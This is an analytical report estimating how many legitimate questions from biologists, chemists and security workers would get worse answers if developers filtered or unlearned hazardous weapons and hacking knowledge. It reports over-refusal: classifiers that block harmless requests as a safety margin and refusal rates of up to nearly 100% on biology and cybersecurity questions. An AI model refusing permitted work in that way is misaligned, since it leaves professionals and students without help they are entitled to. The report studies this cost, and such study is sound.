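In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The original model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so filtering removed a third of its measurable knowledge. The researchers saw no significant loss of useful abilities.

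*The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), a common reference point for unlearning, introduced a widely used set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their unlearning method, RMU, disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text and is meant to leave its processing of ordinary text unchanged. They applied it to Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters.

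| Experiment | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, Chen and colleagues | Weapons | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| Unlearning, Li and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 84% |
| Unlearning, Li and colleagues | Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 83% |
| Unlearning, Li and colleagues | General knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% | 3% |

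The last column is not the same as *d*. Zephyr had the knowledge to answer about 52% of the questions on hazardous biology before unlearning and 8% afterwards, so 43% of all the questions got a worse answer. Unlearning could not worsen the answers to questions it already got wrong. In the filtering experiment, the model had the knowledge to answer under 12% of the questions before removal, and the same calculation gives a *d* of only 4%. The leading models of 2026 have far more of this knowledge, so a removal that worked equally well on them would affect a much larger share of specialists' questions. These experiments therefore probably understate how much removal would affect the users of a current commercial model.

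O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering more strongly in *Deep Ignorance*, because they removed more text and excluded questions that a model could answer from the wording of the options alone. Their filtered models scored close to chance on hazardous biology. Filtering can therefore remove nearly all measurable knowledge of the subject from a model of that size, and the modest effect in Chen and colleagues' study was not due to a limit of the method.

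### Losses on nearby harmless questions

General test scores are a poor guide to what biologists and security workers lose. Li and colleagues found that RMU sharply reduced accuracy on virology and computer security, while accuracy on college biology and college computer science held up. Their general-knowledge test covers 57 subjects, including these four, and the average score fell by only about one point. If all subjects counted equally, a 30-point drop in virology and computer security alone would lower the average by roughly that much. A medical student who asked an ordinary question about how a virus spreads could therefore get a worse answer even though the overall score barely changed.

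Cruder unlearning methods cause more widespread damage. When Li and colleagues applied an older method, SCRUB, to the same model, accuracy fell to 43.8% on hazardous biology and 51.2% on general knowledge. Corrected for guessing, these scores mean the model lost about half of its hazardous biology knowledge and a fifth of its general knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues found that damage grows with the overlap between subjects, which suggests that virologists and immunologists would be affected more than most other users.

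Filtering avoids the damage caused by altering a finished model, but it can still remove harmless knowledge, as the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* did. Tests of unrelated abilities, such as completing everyday sentences, can't show whether the model got worse at vaccine immunology. Measuring that loss would require questions written by people who work in neighbouring fields, sorted by how closely each question relates to the removed material.

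### Blocked questions and missing knowledge

A classifier and a removal can target the same topic but affect different questions. A classifier, for example, interferes more than removal does with requests to edit a paper on a virus. Removal has the larger effect when a question depends on virology but doesn't look like it. If a hospital manager asks how long to keep a room empty after a patient leaves, a classifier would probably let the question through, but a model with less knowledge of how viruses survive in air might give a worse answer.

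A toxicologist who sees a refusal or a fallback notice can ask a colleague, open a handbook or apply for verified access, but removal gives no such warning. Suppose removal makes 40 of 100 answers wrong. An expert who notices 30 of the errors loses time on those and may act on the other ten, while a student might notice only five. Multiple-choice tests count all 40 errors equally and don't record whether the model expressed any doubt.

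Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt, so a closed-book test overstates *d* for an assistant with a search tool. If filtering makes a model get 40% of in-scope questions wrong, and search finds a sufficient source for three-quarters of those, the loss falls to 10%.

Search probably works best for questions with a single published answer, such as the temperature at which a pathogen dies. It helps less when someone has to combine many findings, as in designing an experiment, or doesn't know what to search for. For example, a scientist whose cell culture keeps failing may not know to look up a contaminating virus until the model lists it as a possible cause.

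Documents that users supply may help a model less after unlearning. Methods such as RMU disrupt how the model processes hazardous text, so it can also mishandle a pasted paper on the removed topic. With a classifier, adding a document may even leave an honest user worse off, because a paper on a restricted virus can trigger a fallback in a conversation that would otherwise have continued normally.

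## Estimating the legitimate questions affected

If every leading developer removed the most hazardous biology, chemistry and offensive cybersecurity from its models, professionals in these fields would get very roughly 230,000 worse answers a week. The true number could plausibly be ten times higher or lower. The central figure is the product of the five factors: workers (*W*), adoption rate (*a*), questions per user per week (*q*), the share of questions in scope (*s*) and the share of those that would get a worse answer (*d*).

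### Three cases

All three cases below assume the removal of virology, dangerous bacteria, toxins, highly toxic chemicals and offensive hacking. The narrow case uses the lowest value that seems reasonable for every input, and the wide case uses the highest. Security workers have two rows because specialists in offensive work ask far more in-scope questions than their colleagues. Each cell gives the narrow, middle and wide values in that order.

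| Group | *W*, people | *a* | *q* | *s* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists who need to know how pathogens or toxins work | 80,000 / 220,000 / 600,000 (assumed) | 60% / 70% / 80% (measured) | 3 / 10 / 30 (scaled) | 1% / 5% / 30% (assumed) | 10% / 30% / 80% (scaled) |
| Chemists and safety staff who deal with highly toxic chemicals | 80,000 / 380,000 / 1.8 million (assumed) | 50% / 60% / 70% (assumed) | 2 / 6 / 20 (assumed) | 0.5% / 3% / 15% (assumed) | The same |
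| Offensive security specialists | 30,000 / 90,000 / 270,000 (assumed) | 70% / 80% / 90% (measured) | 5 / 15 / 50 (assumed) | 10% / 25% / 60% (assumed) | The same |
| Other security workers | 2.9 / 4.0 / 5.2 million (scaled) | 50% / 65% / 80% (assumed) | 5 / 15 / 50 (assumed) | 0.2% / 1% / 5% (assumed) | The same |

An input is "measured" if a survey covered roughly the right people, "scaled" if it extends a measurement to other people or other models, and "assumed" if it is a judgement. Only two of the 20 inputs are measured, and both are adoption rates.

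For biologists, the middle *q* of 10 lies between the 6.5 advanced messages a week that OpenAI's figures imply and the 17 scientific messages sent by academics who had applied for free access. Chemists get a lower value because Claude's logs show less use by them than we would expect from the number of chemists. At the middle *s* of 5%, an average biologist in this group asks one in-scope question every two weeks.

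The values of *d* start from the unlearning experiment by Li and colleagues, in which 43% of questions on hazardous biology got worse answers. A leading 2026 model has more knowledge to lose, which could raise the share to 80%. A search tool that corrected three-quarters of the worse answers would lower the share from 43% to about 10%.

For biologists, the middle case is

$$220{,}000 \times 0.70 \times 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.30 \approx 23{,}000$$

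The first two numbers give 154,000 assistant users, who ask 1.54 million work questions a week. Of those questions, 77,000 are in scope, and about 23,000 get a worse answer. The same steps give the other results.

| Worse answers per week | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 140 | 23,000 | 3.5 million |
| Chemists and safety staff | 40 | 12,000 | 3.0 million |
| Offensive security specialists | 1,050 | 81,000 | 5.8 million |
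| Other security workers | 1,450 | 117,000 | 8.3 million |
| Total | 2,700 | 233,000 | 21 million |

Ordinary security staff account for half of the middle total. Only 1% of their questions are in scope, but they outnumber the specialists by more than 40 to one. The security rows leave out China and India, as ISC2's headcount does.

### Which input matters most

The wide result for biologists is 24,000 times the narrow one. We can divide this spread among the factors by taking logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The last column uses squared logarithms, which is the right comparison if the factors vary independently.

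| Factor, for biologists | Wide ÷ narrow | Natural logarithm | Share of the sum | Share of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 7.5 | 2.01 | 20% | 16% |
| *a* | 1.33 | 0.29 | 3% | Under 1% |
| *q* | 10 | 2.30 | 23% | 21% |
| *s* | 30 | 3.40 | 34% | 46% |
| *d* | 8 | 2.08 | 21% | 17% |

The share of in-scope questions therefore contributes the most, and the adoption rate, on which researchers have collected the most data, contributes almost nothing. The ranking is similar for chemists and ordinary security staff. Offensive specialists are an exception because much of their work is in scope by definition, so *s* varies only sixfold and the number of questions they ask matters more.

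Multiplying all the extremes exaggerates the range. Suppose each factor has a 5% chance of being below its narrow value, independently of the others. The chance that all five are that low is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$\sqrt{2.01^2 + 0.29^2 + 2.30^2 + 3.40^2 + 2.08^2} \approx 5.03$$

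This gives a ratio of high end to low end of about 150 instead of 24,000, so a more sensible range for biologists is 1,900 to 290,000 worse answers a week. Applying the method to each group and adding the low ends and the high ends separately gives a total of about 25,000 to 2.3 million. Adding them this way assumes that the errors in the four groups' estimates go in the same direction, which is partly true because all four use the same *d*.

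Better data on *s* would help most. An exact headcount of biologists would cut the ratio from 150 to about 100, while narrowing the range for *s* until its high end is twice its low end would cut the ratio to 44.

The value of *s* is so uncertain partly because it depends on who is asking, even when the restriction stays the same. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic found a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in a general test, most of them science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The rate for a working virologist could be almost anywhere from under 5% to nearly 100%.

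Developers also choose the scope of a restriction, and a wide scope can affect the estimate more than any other uncertainty. Suppose a restriction covered most of biology, so that *W* was 3 million life scientists and 30% of their questions were in scope. With the middle values of *a* and *q*, they would ask 6.3 million in-scope questions a week, about 80 times the 77,000 in the middle case.

### Starting from total traffic

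The opposite approach is to start with all messages sent to AI assistants and narrow them down to the restricted topics. In July 2025, 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent 18 billion messages a week, according to Search Engine Journal. That is about 26 messages per user. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a compilation by the marketing company Superlines, says OpenAI's latest official total is still 2.5 billion messages a day, or 17.5 billion a week.

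The user count is more recent. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that an OpenAI product lead put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026. At 26 messages each, these users would send about 31 billion messages a week.

Use per person may have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Epoch AI, a research group, found that messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025. But ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in the two months before November 2026, and newcomers send fewer messages.

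Search figures suggest a higher total. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the same product lead, puts ChatGPT's search-like queries at about 20% of Google's volume. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reports that Google handles roughly 14 billion searches a day, so ChatGPT would handle about 2.8 billion such queries a day. In July 2025, 24% of ChatGPT conversations were information-seeking, according to Tech Digest. If the same share of messages were searches now, ChatGPT would receive about 82 billion messages a week. But the share had risen from 14% in a year. If it has since reached half, the total falls to 39 billion. One message may also trigger several searches, which would lower the total further.

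Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the app market had fallen to 45.3% by early 2026, while Gemini's had risen to 25.2%. Dividing ChatGPT's 31 billion weekly messages by 0.453 gives about 68 billion a week for all assistants. This step adds another uncertainty, because the shares are of the app market rather than of messages, and they may miss people who use an assistant inside another product, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp.

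The next step is to estimate how many messages concern advanced science or mathematics. OpenAI counted nearly 8.4 million of these a week at the end of 2025. ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users in early 2026, who would have sent about 23 billion messages a week, so about one message in 2,800 was on these subjects. Applying that share to the total of 68 billion gives 25 million a week. Projecting the 8.4 million forward at its 2025 growth rate and dividing by ChatGPT's market share gives 27 million, so the result depends little on the uncertain total.

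The last step is not based on data. If 15% of advanced messages concern biology or chemistry, and 7% of those involve pathogens, toxins or highly toxic chemicals, about 1% of advanced messages are in scope. That is 250,000 questions a week, about twice the 118,000 in-scope questions that biologists, chemists and safety staff ask in the middle case.

The difference is in the expected direction, because OpenAI's count includes students and engineers outside these professions. The count also leaves out simple in-scope questions, which has the opposite effect. The two methods agree partly by luck, since changing the 7% to 1% would reduce the top-down result to under 40,000.

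Total traffic is better evidence against the wide case. In that case, biologists, chemists and safety staff would ask 8.1 million in-scope questions a week, equal to about a third of all advanced science messages on all assistants, including those on mathematics, physics and computer science. That share is hard to believe, even if many in-scope questions are too simple to count as advanced. The traffic data has no comparable count of security questions, so this check can't rule out the wide case for security workers.

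A top-down estimate based on classifier rates is far higher. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of a public collection of chatbot conversations, found that common topics averaged about one to three turns, where a turn is a message and its reply. At 2.5 messages per conversation, 68 billion messages a week are 27 billion conversations. After August, biology fallbacks on Fable 5 occurred in at most roughly 0.75% of sessions. If that rate applied to all assistants, it would affect 200 million conversations a week, well over a thousand times the professionals' 118,000 questions.

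Most of this gap is easy to explain. The 0.75% is an upper limit, and people who pay for Fable 5 probably ask more technical questions than the average ChatGPT user. Fable 5's classifier also covers more topics than the removal assumed here, and blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin. But the first method omits blocked requests from patients, students and other people outside the professions.

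Developers and benchmark researchers have published related measures that each cover only part of the calculation. Anthropic's session rate reflects real use and needs no headcount, but it doesn't separate virologists from patients or show how much worse the second model's answers were. The refusal rates of 7% to 74% that Wintermute and colleagues found are close to the range assumed for *d*, but they measure blocking rather than removal and don't show how often specialists give models such tasks. Multiplying the factors requires more guesses than either method, but it estimates how many people and questions are affected.

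### Students, patients and developers

Professionals are probably a minority of the people who ask in-scope questions. If one in 20 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one in-scope question a year, such as how ricin acts on the body, they would ask 60 million a year, or 1.15 million a week. That is ten times as many as biologists, chemists and safety staff ask in the middle case. These professionals would ask at least half of all in-scope questions on biology and chemistry only if at most about one message in 290,000 across all assistants were in scope.

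Many of the other people who ask these questions are students. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which analysed conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that people aged 18 to 25 used ChatGPT more for education and programming than older people did.

But removal should harm elementary answers less than specialist ones. A developer can remove advanced virology and still leave the model with textbook explanations of infection, especially if it filters carefully. If 3% of the public's 1.15 million questions and 30% of the professionals' questions got worse answers, each group would receive about 35,000 worse answers a week. A cruder removal that damaged textbook knowledge would affect the public far more.

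Software developers are probably the largest group missing from the cybersecurity headcounts. If ten million of them each asked once a month whether a bug was exploitable, they would ask 2.3 million such questions a week, compared with 660,000 in-scope questions a week from security workers in the middle case. But a developer who only wants to fix a bug may not need the exploit itself.

The estimate of 233,000 therefore covers only professionals. The total for all honest users could be several times higher, but surveys of scientists and security staff can't show by how much.

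### Weighting by time lost

Weighting each affected question by the time its asker loses would separate trivial losses from serious ones. Logs don't record that time, so the shares and times below are assumptions.

| Affected question | Share | Time lost | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 80% | 5 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Working out a protocol or reading a result | 18% | 30 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
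| Designing a vaccine, experiment or test | 2% | 8 hours | 9.6 minutes |
| All | 100% | | 19 minutes |

Biologists would lose about 7,300 hours a week to their 23,000 worse answers, at 19 minutes each. That is the working time of about 180 full-time staff, or an average of two minutes a week for each of the 220,000 people in the group. If every group had the same mix, the total of 233,000 worse answers would lose them about 74,000 hours a week, the working time of about 1,850 full-time staff.

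Design problems are only 2% of the affected questions in this example, but they account for half of the time lost. Their share of the questions could be much higher than 2%, because removal probably harms difficult answers more often than easy ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 in-scope questions are lookups and ten are design problems. Suppose also that 10% of the lookups get a worse answer, because a search tool can find most of the missing facts, compared with 80% of the design problems. The removal then affects nine lookups and eight design problems, and the average loss per affected question is nearly four hours instead of 19 minutes.

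The overall *d* in that example is 17%, lower than in the middle case, yet the time lost per in-scope question is almost seven times as high. A low average *d* is therefore weak evidence that a removal does little harm. Researchers would need to estimate *d* separately for easy and difficult questions.

The losses from errors that nobody notices are even harder to estimate. A wrong storage temperature may look like a five-minute loss but ruin a month's worth of samples. But some losses will be close to zero because the user would have checked the answer in a handbook anyway.

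### Agents

The message is becoming a worse unit of measurement as people hand whole tasks to agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users* reports that agentic work through Codex now makes up 99.8% of OpenAI's weekly output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) "across the company". That probably refers to use by OpenAI's own staff, who aren't typical users. But at a company where agents produce nearly all the output, counting the messages people type would miss most of what the models do.

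Tasks are a better unit to count than typed messages or requests to the model. An analyst might type one message asking an agent to analyse a piece of malware, and the agent might then send the model 40 requests about how the code works. If removal makes the agent fail, the analyst loses one task.

With this unit, *q* would be tasks per week, *s* the share of tasks with at least one in-scope step, and *d* the share of those tasks that fail or take longer. The values for messages can't be reused. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of being in scope, 39% of tasks with 100 steps would contain at least one in-scope step. The share would be lower if in-scope steps cluster in the same tasks.

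Agents may also recover from missing knowledge better than a chatbot that answers once, since they can search, run code and test a result. *d* per task could therefore fall even as *s* rises, and it is unclear which effect is larger without logs organised by task. The estimate of 233,000 applies best to questions that people type themselves, and an estimate for 2027 based on messages would probably be less useful.

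### If only one developer removes the knowledge

The three cases assume that all leading developers act together. If only one does, some of its users can take their questions elsewhere. Let *N* be the number of affected questions when every developer removes the knowledge, *m* the developer's share of these questions, and *r* the share of the affected questions that users take to an equally good model. Then

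$$\text{worse answers} = N \times m \times (1 - r)$$

If *N* is 233,000 and a developer has a quarter of the market, 58,000 questions would be affected before any users switched to another developer. If users took half of those questions elsewhere, 29,000 would remain, about an eighth of *N*.

The value of *r* depends on whether users know that another model might do better. They learn this from a fallback notice, and if they then moved 90% of affected questions, fewer than 6,000 would still get a worse answer. Removal produces no notice, so someone new to the subject may stay with the weaker model for months. Employers also limit switching when they approve only one assistant.

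Users can sometimes switch to another model from the same developer. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Opus 5 does not apply a fallback to questions about biology and chemistry. A Fable 5 user who expects an interruption on such questions can start with Opus 5 and avoid changing models halfway through. Penetration testers gain less from switching, because Opus 5 also falls back to the older Opus 4.8 on requests to generate exploits.

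Switching also takes time and can cost money. A researcher may have to pay for a second subscription, move files and check whether the other company's privacy terms allow unpublished data. If each of 29,000 switched questions took an extra two minutes, the total would be about 970 hours a week, compared with 9,200 hours at 19 minutes each.

People who want the knowledge for an attack can also switch to another model, and they may search for one more persistently than a student with a deadline. When only one developer removes the knowledge, switching therefore reduces both the loss to honest users and the protection that the removal was meant to provide. If all the leading developers removed it, both groups would be left with open-weight models, the best of which are some months behind theirs.
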